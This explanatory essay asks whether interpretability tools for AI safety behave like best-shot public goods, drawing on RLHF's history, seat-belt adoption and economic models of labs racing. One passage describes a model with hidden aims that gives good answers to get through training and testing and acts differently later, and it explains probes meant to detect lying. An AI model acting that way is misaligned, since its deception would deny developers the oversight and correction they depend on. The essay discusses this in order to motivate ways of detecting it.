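# AI safety breakthroughs that one lab can make and every developer can use: the case of interpretability tools

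## What a best-shot public good is

A best-shot public good is one that everybody can use and whose level depends on the largest single effort to supply it. The recipe for a vaccine is a standard example. Once one team has worked out how to make the vaccine, any country with a suitable factory can follow the recipe, and weaker attempts elsewhere don't make it better or worse. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why one party can supply some shared goods alone while others need everybody to take part.

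Some research into making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe may follow the same pattern, with one lab finding a method that other developers can easily copy. A lab here is a company that trains the most capable AI models and does its own safety research. Interpretability, the study of what a model represents and computes internally, is often suggested as an example.

### Two properties, and the one that knowledge can lack

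Economists call a good public when it is non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can practically keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits the modern statement of the first property to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and of the second to Richard Musgrave in 1959. A streetlight has both properties, while a grain of rice has neither. Some goods have only one. A stock of fish that no one can easily fence off is non-excludable, but it is rival because fishing boats deplete it. A film showing is non-rival because many people can watch at once, but it is excludable because the cinema can turn people away. Economists call goods that are non-rival but excludable club goods.

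Knowledge always has the first property, because one person's use leaves no less of it for others. Paul Romer put this fact at the centre of the theory of growth, and Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, illustrates it with oral rehydration therapy. Sugar and a few cheap salts and minerals, dissolved in water in the right proportions, save children who would otherwise die of diarrhoea, and no amount of use makes the formula scarcer. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, acknowledges that teaching someone differential calculus may cost a good deal, but people who have learned it can go on using it without imposing further costs on anybody.

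The second property depends on what the discoverer does. As Stiglitz observes in *Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, anyone can use a theorem after its author publishes it, but metallurgy firms keep trade secrets. A rival can analyse a new alloy to learn exactly which metals are in it and still fail to work out how the firm made it. Patents fall between publication and secrecy, because the inventor discloses the details in return for an exclusive right to use them for a limited time.

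Secrecy is also imperfect. David notes that when a firm produces a result nobody else can match, others learn that it can be done, which is a step towards finding out how.

A safety method that a lab keeps secret is not yet a public good. Other developers could use it without leaving the lab any less of it, but they have no access to it, so it resembles a club good with one member. Publishing the method makes it a public good to the extent that the lab includes what others need to repeat the work. A tool offered only as a paid service would still be excludable, even if thousands used it.

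According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea of a steam engine is a public good, but a particular steam engine is not. Similarly, the computing power and staff time that a developer spends on running someone else's published method are not public goods.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

Non-rivalry and non-excludability leave open how individual efforts combine. The usual assumption in economics was that they add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer set two other rules beside that one. For a weakest-link good the amount available to everyone equals the smallest individual effort, and for a best-shot good it equals the largest. If *x*ᵢ stands for the effort of party *i* and *X* for the total available, the three rules are:

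- Summation: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- Best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Suppose three labs make efforts of 2, 5 and 9 units. The table shows the total under each rule, and how it changes when either the weakest or the strongest lab adds 2 units.

| Rule | Efforts of 2, 5 and 9 | Weakest rises from 2 to 4 | Strongest rises from 9 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
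| Summation | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 11 |

Under summation, extra work counts the same whichever lab does it. Under the weakest-link rule, only the weakest lab's extra work counts, so a donor should fund that lab. Under the best-shot rule, the donor should fund the leading lab instead. The efforts of 2 and 5 add nothing to the total under this rule, though they may still have been worth making before anyone knew which lab would succeed.

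Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone has only as much protection as the least diligent neighbour provides. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, showed that this does not always hold. On a square island split in half between two owners, each has a coast equal to two sides of the square. An owner who distrusts the neighbour can build a dyke down the middle as well, and is then safe whatever the neighbour does, with only 50% more dyke. So the weakest-link rule applies only where parties cannot wall themselves off, or where doing so costs too much. Whether either condition holds for AI developers is an empirical question.

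Most real cases probably lie between the pure rules. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to a diagram in the original article, describes goods for which every effort counts but smaller efforts count for more. For example, weighting the three labs' efforts by 1, ½ and ¼, from smallest to largest, gives a total of 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75. Two more units from the weakest lab would add 2 to the total, while two more from the strongest would add only 0.5.

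Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, cover the whole range with a single formula. Leaving out its weights, it is

*X* = (*x*₁^ρ + *x*₂^ρ + … + *x*ₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the number ρ fixes the kind of good. At ρ = 1 the formula is plain addition and gives 16 for the three labs. At ρ = 2 it gives about 10.5, at ρ = 4 about 9.2, and as ρ grows it closes in on 9, the best shot. Large negative values of ρ take it towards the minimum. Cornes and Hartley call the goods near the two ends "better shot" and "weaker link". A safety method that one lab invents and others then improve a little would be a better-shot good, since the leader supplies most of the value and the followers some of it.

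The rules also change each party's incentives. With a best-shot good, each party is tempted to free ride by waiting for someone else to provide it. With a weakest-link good, a party that holds back lowers its own protection along with everybody else's, so it doesn't have that temptation. The danger is instead that parties expect little of each other and so do little, since nobody gains by doing more than the rest. Cornes and Hartley show that any common level of effort, from zero up to the level that the least ambitious party would choose, can sustain itself once everybody expects it.

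### Barrett's five kinds of global public good

In *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, applied these distinctions to goods that countries share. Barrett sorted these goods into five types and asked, for each type, whether countries need to cooperate, whether they need to share costs, and whether an agreement would be hard to enforce. The answers below come from Barrett's table as reproduced by the research group AI Impacts (2016). Barrett calls a best-shot good a "single best effort" good.

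| Type | Example | Need for cooperation | Need for shared financing | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Asteroid defence | Often, to decide what to do and who pays | When countries supply the good jointly | Not normally |
| Weakest link | Disease eradication | Yes, to set minimum standards for all | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | Climate change mitigation | Yes, to settle each country's part | Yes, with rich countries helping poorer ones | Yes |
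| Mutual restraint | Non-use of nuclear weapons | Yes, to agree what not to do | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Standards for measuring time | Yes, to choose one standard | No | No, but enough countries must join |

Best-shot public goods stand out because nobody has to enforce contributions. If one country deflects the asteroid, it hardly matters that the others did nothing. Sometimes a country will supply such a good without being asked. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett says that for this to happen, one country's own benefit must exceed the whole cost. The polio vaccines met this condition. The March of Dimes, an American charity, paid for the research on both vaccines with American patients in mind, and the rest of the world got the knowledge as well.

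A best-shot good needs only one willing supplier. Vaccines for tropical diseases have lacked one because the countries that could afford the research do not suffer from the diseases. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only a tenth of the world's health research money went to the nine-tenths of the disease burden that falls on the poorest people. *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's book, adds that even where several countries would each gain by acting alone, each would prefer that another country pay.

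Polio also shows how one type of public good can depend on another. Knowing how to make the vaccine is a best-shot good. Eradicating the disease is a weakest-link good, since one country that fails to stop transmission keeps the virus circulating for everyone. When Barrett wrote, eradication campaigns had succeeded against only one human disease, smallpox. About $100 million of extra spending over some ten years brought benefits of roughly $1.35 billion a year. The campaign still came close to failing, even though a vaccine existed throughout. Voluntary contributions from abroad were meagre, and the historians Barrett quotes attribute the narrow success partly to lucky political developments.

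AI Impacts also found more than one type of public good when it applied Barrett's scheme to the problem of building a safe AI far more capable than people. It classed the technical work, such as giving the system the right values and keeping it under control, as a single best effort when taken in isolation, and the agreement not to seize the benefits for one country as mutual restraint. The two interact because governments that fear a rival will seize the benefits may race, which takes time away from the technical work. The analysis assumes that governments run AI development, although AI Impacts noted that industry led it at the time.

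The last column of Barrett's table applies differently to companies than to governments. Enforcement among countries is hard because no world government can tax or compel them, but a state can tax and compel the companies on its own territory. A weakest-link problem among careless developers should therefore be easier to solve than the table suggests if they are all in one jurisdiction, though the table's answer probably holds if they are in several.

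### What interpretability tools read

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every word or piece of a word. Researchers call these lists activations. An ordinary user sees only the model's final text. Seeing the activations requires white-box access, which is the ability to read the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers fixed by training. A model's owner has this access, and so does anyone who downloads a model with published weights.

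The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to detect lying. The researcher collects many examples in which a model asserts something false that it has the information to get right, and many in which it answers honestly. The next step is to record the activations in both groups and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

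*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the activation, *w* and *b* are the numbers the researcher fits when training the probe, and σ maps any value into the range from 0 to 1. A probe takes little compute to train and run, but the researcher must know in advance what to look for and have trustworthy examples of it. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

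A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list, *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In its basic form, training minimises

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

where *â* is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding and the second penalises the use of many entries at once, with λ setting the balance between them. The hope is that each entry will come to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a topic, a tone or perhaps an intention to mislead. Researchers then read through the passages that make a given entry large and try to give it a name. Some entries resist naming. Natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of tool, produce a description in words directly.

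Interpretability tools might matter to every developer because models could have hidden aims. Developers train and test models largely on their outputs. A model may answer well because it has the aims its developer intended, or because it has other aims and has learned that good answers get it through training and testing. The two look alike on the tests. A developer who relies on behaviour alone could release the second model believing it to be the first, and might find out only when the model met a situation in which its real aims called for different behaviour. A tool that exposed deception or a concealed aim in a model's activations could tell the two apart before release. The problem comes from how developers train models, not from any one company's product, so a method that solved it at one lab would meet a need that all developers have.

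### Discovery, release and adoption

One lab's work must go through three steps, discovery, release and adoption, before it makes everyone safer. Discovery happens when a team has a method that works, at least on its own models. Release is the decision to give others what they need to use the method, which may be a paper, the code, a trained tool or access to a service. Adoption happens when another developer runs the method on its own models and acts on what it finds. To do so, that developer must give up some staff time, computing power, speed or model quality.

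The best-shot rule describes discovery well, but it is less useful for understanding release, which the discoverer chooses, and adoption, which each developer decides separately. Jones notes that people may not use an idea even when any number of them could. Patents can restrict its use, and people can forget it, as happened with Roman concrete.

Suppose the three labs' efforts of 2, 5 and 9 now stand for how well each can check its own models. As long as the leader keeps its method secret, the other two labs remain at 2 and 5. Releasing it makes 9 possible for all three. If the middle lab then adopts the method but the weakest decides that it costs too much, the labs stand at 2, 9 and 9. How much of an improvement that is depends on whom a bad model harms. If it mainly harms the customers of the lab that built it, the middle lab's customers are much safer, and nothing changes for the customers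 of the other two. If one bad model can do serious damage to anybody, the weakest lab's 2 still sets the level of protection for everyone.

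## The case that one lab's breakthrough can serve every developer

Optimists about that example expect even the weakest lab to adopt the leader's method eventually, because using a method usually takes far fewer resources than inventing it. If they are right, funders should put their money where a discovery is most likely, and labs should give the results away. People have argued for parts of this position since at least 2016. The best precedent is training from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop and which became standard among chatbot makers.

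### Who has made the case

*Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016), an AI Impacts article, classed the technical problems of safe AI, taken in isolation, as a "single best effort". Wulfsohn expected governments to make a substantial attempt at these problems if they were not racing one another. That prediction covers who will pay for the discovery but not whether others will adopt it. Wulfsohn was writing about the first AI system far beyond human ability, which might give whoever controlled it unprecedented power over the world. If there is only one such system, only its builder needs the safety method. Several companies now offer models of similar ability, so the "single best effort" label fits today only if the other companies adopt what the leader finds.

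Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed the wider literature on collective action, meaning situations in which the outcome depends on what people with different interests do. According to de Neufville's summary, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the difficulty depends partly on whether one actor's effort is enough or many must contribute, and partly on the kind of good involved. Private and common interests are easiest to reconcile when a good is excludable but non-rivalrous, since the supplier can charge for access and one person's use leaves no less for others. An interpretability tool sold as a service would fit this description, but it would exclude any developer unwilling to pay, who may well be the one the optimists most need to reach.

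*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* describes the "best-shot" model, which covers breakthroughs that can benefit everyone once somebody has made them. Blomquist, Siegel and fourteen colleagues, from institutions that include Oxford, Tsinghua and the Carnegie Endowment, published the paper in March 2025. They suggest that the model might apply to fundamental advances in areas such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) and robustness (keeping a system working properly on unusual or hostile inputs). They recommend concentrating resources on key technical challenges while making sure that the solutions can reach the whole world.

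Blomquist and colleagues discuss interpretability earlier in the paper, not among the examples in that passage. They write that advances in interpretability or robustness typically generate knowledge that intellectual property rights may restrict for a time, but that eventually influences practice across the field. They also note that AI safety researchers have traditionally posted their papers and code openly. This supports the view that interpretability findings spread, but not the stronger claim that one breakthrough would be enough for every developer. They treat other parts of AI safety, such as monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI, as weakest-link problems.

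### From costly discovery to free release

The argument starts from a difference between what goes into safety research and what comes out. Blomquist and colleagues note that computing power, funding and specialised talent are all rivalrous, while the resulting knowledge often is not. Suppose a method costs *D* to discover and *a* to put into use, and *n* developers need it. The total bills are:

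- Every developer invents its own: *n*(*D* + *a*)
- One invents it and the rest copy: *D* + *na*

If a method costs 100 to discover and 5 to adopt, ten developers who each discover and adopt it on their own spend 1,050 in total. They spend 150 if one lab discovers it and all ten adopt it. Most of this saving disappears if the other nine have to redo most of the research before the method works for them.

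Even if one lab's breakthrough can serve every developer, whether funders should back a single team depends on how predictable the research is. If five teams work independently and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Backing one team would be better only if the extra money raised that team's chance above 67%. For research as uncertain as interpretability, funding several labs to work on the same problem probably makes more sense than funding one.

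Somebody must also be willing to pay for the research. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do, and suggest that powerful states may sometimes be such actors. They also see a risk that companies will invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to bear the costs and share the results.

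The last step is to release the breakthrough. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that states as well as companies should do this. "Alignment" here means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. In the essay's example, the United States has found a better way to detect deceptive outputs. The essay argues that keeping the method secret would leave rivals with less safe systems, and one of them might lose control of an AI. Publishing it would make the rivals safer too, and the United States would keep its lead because the method does not help anyone train a bigger model. The essay describes this as trading "one second of lead time for moving the doomsday clock back ten minutes", though these figures are not estimates.

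A selfish developer might still have reason to publish. Suppose two rivals each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would harm both, and a new method halves the risk for anyone who uses it.

| Who uses the method | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither | 19% |
| Only the discoverer | 14.5% |
| Both | 9.75% |

The discoverer gains almost five percentage points of safety by giving the method away. This is worthwhile if the rival uses the method and gets no other advantage from it. But if a disaster would harm only the customers of the developer that caused it, the discoverer gains nothing from the rival's improvement and needs another reason to publish.

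The essay concedes that some methods, including training from human feedback, improve capability as well as safety. It places interpretability tools among those with minimal capability gains, and for mixed methods it suggests removing the sensitive details or accepting a small disadvantage. More awkwardly, it concedes that state agencies would not publish their methods voluntarily and that democratic institutions would have to compel them. Agencies may be secretive out of habit, but they may also see strategic disadvantages in publishing, whereas the essay says there are none.

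### How good tools could change what is normal

A developer may adopt a tool because it is cheap, or because going without it has started to look negligent. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another writer's interpretation of conversations with Olah, gives an argument for the second reason. Olah is an interpretability researcher who led a team at OpenAI at the time. Developers then normally knew nothing about how their models worked inside. Olah thought that once partial understanding became normal, what developers still didn't understand might become glaring.

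Olah draws an analogy with building bridges. People who have only seen builders pile up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge. Once they have watched someone carefully analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when a builder skips the analysis.

If Olah is right, even an incomplete breakthrough at one lab would put pressure on the others. A developer's customers, regulators and staff could ask why it had not run a check that its competitors ran. Olah also hoped that developers would use the tools to design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. That would give developers their own reason to learn the tools, although it could also speed up capability work.

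The argument is a forecast, and the analogy to bridge building gives it only limited support. Bridge builders are bound by building codes and courts as well as professional norms, so their care doesn't show that norms are enough. A partial tool could also make people less careful if they took a passed check as proof that a model was safe.

### Training from human feedback as a precedent

A language model that has only been through pretraining, its first and largest round of training, only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, internet gambling rules and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, answered in two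 sentences.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an important part of that further training. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. In the usual version it gives each answer a score *r* so that

*P*(a person prefers A to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

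where σ turns the difference into a probability, as it does in a probe. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point.

Researchers had trained simpler systems on people's scores before this. Lambert cites a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others as the primary reference. They trained an AI to play Atari games using people's preferences between clips of play. Later papers applied the method to summarising, following instructions and answering questions from web pages. Safety was a large part of the motive. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano defends his reasons for working on the method from 2017 to 2020 and responds to critics who think the work did more harm than good.

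In 2022 OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The two main training runs for the largest version took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second.) This additional training used less than 2% as much computing as the original, yet it improved the model's helpfulness to users more than a hundredfold increase in size would have. The paper presented RLHF as an alignment technique with a low "tax", the field's word for the burden of adopting a technique, and warned that developers might not adopt techniques with a high one.

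*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that models lost more of their other abilities as training pushed the reward higher. Of the remedies it compared, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best tradeoff between reward and retained abilities.

Publication did not lead to immediate adoption. Anthropic published extensive research on RLHF through 2022, and OpenAI said the technique was crucial to ChatGPT, which came out late that year. Yet Lambert recalls that many companies still doubted they needed it, since training on good example answers seemed to be enough. The doubt lasted longest among groups that publish their methods and models, such as universities, which could not afford the $100,000 to $1 million for data that a large company could easily spend.

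Direct preference optimisation, a follow-up method published in May 2023, helped to close the gap. It solves the same mathematical problem as RLHF without a separate reward model. Months passed before anyone used it to train an influential model, because people first had to find out that it worked well only when they adjusted the model in smaller steps. By late 2023, according to Lambert, developers had to train on preferences to release a good model. Preference training looks more like a "better-shot" good than a pure best-shot one, since the followers made the leaders' method cheaper and easier to use.

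The full recipes spread less well than the idea. Lambert describes a persistent gap between the leading companies, which combine many stages of training, and open groups that struggle to reproduce the companies' techniques or even learn what they are. Every developer that uses the method is also exposed to its weaknesses. The reward is at best a stand-in for what people want, and a model trained too hard on it gets better at earning reward without getting better at the task.

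Companies probably adopted RLHF mostly because it was commercially useful. They held back while they thought a simpler method would give them an equally good product, and Lambert judges that those that embraced RLHF early "ended up winning out". RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT's success is harder to settle. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact and argued that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system. The participant left Anthropic out of this comparison because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

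Christiano replied that RLHF had improved the model only modestly compared with training on examples, and that the underlying model had become much stronger since GPT-3. Christiano also expected that other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway, unless a cruder method worked just as well. The other participant later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as an example of commercial failure without RLHF, but that example relied on a third person's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

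The two disagreed about whether the industry needed safety researchers to arrive at RLHF. On either account, developers wanted RLHF because it might give them a better product. The safety motive explains much of the early research, and perhaps the openness about it, but little of the later adoption. Interpretability tools mostly lack this advantage. Reading a model's activations does not by itself improve the model's answers, so developers would have a commercial reason to do it only if it helped them fix faults that customers notice, or if customers began to ask for it.

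### Premises that evidence could test

For one lab's interpretability breakthrough to protect everyone, six claims have to hold:

1. The tool works on other developers' models. An outside team could plant faults in a model from a different developer and count how many the published tool finds.
2. It is good enough to act on. It would have to catch hidden aims that tests of behaviour miss, with so few false alarms that a developer would delay a release because of it.
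3. Labs release enough for others to repeat the work while it is still useful. One measure is the time between a lab's first use of a tool and the first successful replication elsewhere.
4. Adoption is cheap for followers too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which describes a way to make models safer by adding synthetic text to their training data, counts both added complexity and lost capability as costs, and predicts that developers are likelier to use techniques that keep both low. Researchers could check this by comparing the uptake of published tools with what each costs to run.
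5. Releasing the tool gives rivals little capability gain. If their models became markedly better at ordinary tasks because of it, the discoverer would have given up more than a second of lead time.
6. Developers use the tool even when it does nothing for sales. The history of RLHF is almost no help here, because RLHF made products better. A direct test would be to count how many developers run a published tool before each release, including those with the weakest safety records.

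## The case that safety still depends on the least careful developer

Critics of the best-shot view can accept that one lab may make the discovery for everyone and still object that an interpretability tool protects people only from models whose developers run it and act on what it finds. An accident at any one developer could harm everybody. Blomquist and colleagues compare the problem to infectious disease, which can arise in one place and cross borders. Critics can also argue that developers who adopt the tool will use the added safety to move faster.

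### A tool protects only where developers use it

In the first objection, the problem has two stages. Discovery, the first stage, follows the best-shot rule. If *x*ᵢ is the share of accident risk that lab *i*'s own best method could remove, the best available tool could remove a share *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

In the second stage, each developer decides how much of the tool to adopt. Developer *i* gets *a*ᵢ*X*, where *a*ᵢ is 0 if it ignores the tool and 1 if it uses the tool fully. If its yearly chance of causing a disaster was *p*ᵢ without the tool, the chance is now *p*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ*X*). The world gets through the year safely only if every developer does, so the combined risk is

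*R* = 1 − [1 − *p*₁(1 − *a*₁*X*)] × … × [1 − *p*ₙ(1 − *a*ₙ*X*)]

Suppose five developers each have a 2% yearly chance of disaster, and the tool cuts that risk by 80%, to 0.4%, for any developer that adopts it. The table gives the combined risk for this case and then for one in which the fifth developer is much more careless than the rest. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that accidents at different developers are independent.

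| Who adopts the tool | All five start at 2% | Four start at 2%, the fifth at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| The first four | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| Only the fifth | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| All five | 2.0% | 3.6% |

Under a pure best-shot rule, the risk in the first case would drop to 2.0% as soon as one lab made the discovery. Under a pure weakest-link rule, it would stay at 9.6% until the last developer joined. With four adopters, the risk falls to 3.6%, a drop that is about four-fifths of the largest possible one. This result lies between the two rules because each adopter removes only its own part of the danger. When the individual risks are small, the combined risk is close to their sum, so the effect of adoption roughly follows the summation rule, with each developer weighted by how dangerous it is.

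Those weights matter a great deal when one developer is careless. In the second case, adoption by the four careful developers brings only about two-fifths of the possible improvement. Adoption by the careless developer alone would bring more than that.

A better tool would reduce the combined risk only slightly if the fifth developer still refused to use it. If it removed 95% of the risk from each developer using it, the combined risk would fall from 11.4% to 10.4%, and even a perfect tool would leave 10%. If all five used it, the same improvement would lower the risk from 3.6% to 0.9%. Further research is therefore worth most once the most dangerous developers are using the tool, and past a certain point a funder would do better to pay for adoption than for research.

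The most dangerous developer may well be the one that refuses to use interpretability tools. A company that is careless with its models is probably also reluctant to devote staff time and computing power to checking them. It would bear the whole burden of adopting the tools, while most of the benefit would go to other people. If its government made the tools compulsory, the company might move to a country with lighter rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight".

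### The three-point seat belt

The seat belt is a well-documented case of a safety invention that spread freely and then went largely unused. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern belt, which crosses the chest and hips and fastens with one hand. Volvo filed for a patent in Sweden in August 1958 and began making the belt standard in its cars for the Nordic market the following year.

Volvo says in one company history that anybody could use the patent, and in another that it made the patent available to all car makers immediately. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a short biography, suggests a later date, around 1963, when every new Volvo had front belts. Either way, rival manufacturers had been free to use the best design for more than two decades by 1985, when most Americans still did not wear a belt.

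Putting belts in cars was not enough either, because most people did not wear them. American federal rules required lap and shoulder belts in new cars from 1968. Manufacturers then added buzzers and lights to remind drivers, but according to the National Academies these raised use to only about 28% in some 1973 models. MMWR, the bulletin of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), later reported that 15% of vehicle occupants nationwide wore belts in early 1985, as the first state belt-use laws took effect.

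Most Americans who didn't wear seat belts believed that belts saved lives. Marist Poll cites a 1985 study, commissioned by car makers, in which 86% of Americans held that belief but only 41% used belts. Actual use may have been even lower, since people tend to overstate their belt use in surveys.

New York's seat belt law was the first in the country. CDC's *Perspectives in Disease Prevention and Health Promotion Seat Belt Use* reports roadside counts there that put belt use at 16% before the law, 57% three months after it took effect and 46% after nine months. But national use rose over the longer term, reaching 82% by 2005 and 87% by 2014, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Laws probably caused only part of that rise, since habits and cars also changed.

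Germany provides a cleaner test because it required people to wear seat belts years before it fined them for not doing so. According to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, from the German patent office (DPMA), new cars had to have belts from 1974 and people had to wear them from 1976, but there was no fine until 1 August 1984. Critics complained of lost freedom or doubted that belts worked. When the fine of 40 marks came in, use rose from about 60% to over 90%.

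In terms of the two-stage model, *X* was high from 1959 and *a* stayed low for a generation. The comparison with AI is imperfect. A belt mostly protects its wearer, so drivers had a selfish reason to adopt it that a careless AI developer may lack, since much of the harm from its accident would fall on others. Putting on a belt also takes a few seconds, whereas using an interpretability tool could delay a product. On the other hand, persuading a few companies with expert staff may be easier than persuading millions of drivers to change a habit.

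### Spending the added safety on speed

A lab whose models seem safer may train the next one sooner, just as a driver who feels protected by a seat belt may drive faster. Drivers do not appear to have cancelled the benefit of seat belts by driving faster. CDC reports that deaths among vehicle occupants fell by 17% in the first nine months of New York's seat belt law. In the first year of compulsory seat belts in Britain, hospitals received 15% fewer crash patients and admitted 25% fewer. But labs have a stronger motive than drivers to speed up, because the first to reach a new level of capability may win the market. That motive is the subject of two economic models from 2026.

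Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. That September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capabilities so that safety work can catch up. In the model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), while safety advances by itself at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is above the safety level, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

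The outcome depends on the effective hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's term for the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing only its own.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
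- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level, each would earn 0.40 by pacing together and 0.345 by racing, relative to its starting profit. They might still race, because a firm with a small lead that slowed down while its rival kept racing would earn 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced too.

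Faster safety progress lowers both limits, which favours pacing. It also makes racing less dangerous by lowering the effective hazard, because a racing firm pulls ahead of safety more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, on balance, faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain. Whether it can end the race depends on how risk grows. If danger jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes safety, sufficiently fast safety progress removes the racing equilibrium. If danger starts at zero and rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed. With the example's other values, this happens when each unit of gap adds less than about 4 to the hazard rate. In the example, each unit adds about 6.4, so faster safety progress would eventually leave pacing as the only equilibrium.

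A single breakthrough is more like a jump in the safety level than a permanent increase in how fast that level rises. Suppose two firms are pacing exactly at the safety level when a breakthrough arrives. Under the pacing strategy, both race until their capabilities reach the new safety level, then pace again. If the jump is worth one unit and *g* is ½, this takes two units of time. The breakthrough gives them more capable models at no added risk, which is valuable, but it leaves no lasting margin of safety.

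Fudenberg and Koh leave out the choices that the two-stage model is about. In their model, safety arrives from outside at no cost and covers both firms equally, so neither has to pay for research or adopt anything. That assumption favors the best-shot view. The assumption that firms care only about their own profits works against it, because pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else. In an extension, firms keep new models in-house for a while before releasing them, which makes pacing harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

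*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a safety improvement racing labs would undo. It models three labs over the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, spends 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, while a commercial prize tends to go to whoever arrives early. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5.

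In the starting case, labs devote half their computing power to capability research, the stretch takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the last two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrations. Gan then raises the "safety yield", the knowledge that a month of safety research adds. A powerful interpretability tool that every lab used could plausibly raise it.

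| Safety yield, compared with the starting case | Risk if labs kept their old speed | Share of computing power labs choose for capability research | Risk at the new speed | Part of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 75% | 50% | 75% | none |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% | 29% |

When safety research improves, a delay removes less danger, so labs speed up. Speeding up cancels between a quarter and a third of the safety gain. That is a serious loss, but the breakthrough still makes everyone safer.

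The discount does not always apply either. When the yield is a quarter lower than in the starting case, labs also race at the maximum speed of 95%, because they would learn too little by waiting, and the risk is 89%. Raising the yield from there to the starting case would cut the risk to about 81% if labs kept their speed, but in the model they slow down to 50% and the risk falls to 75%. So a breakthrough that made safety research productive enough to be worth waiting for could slow the race.

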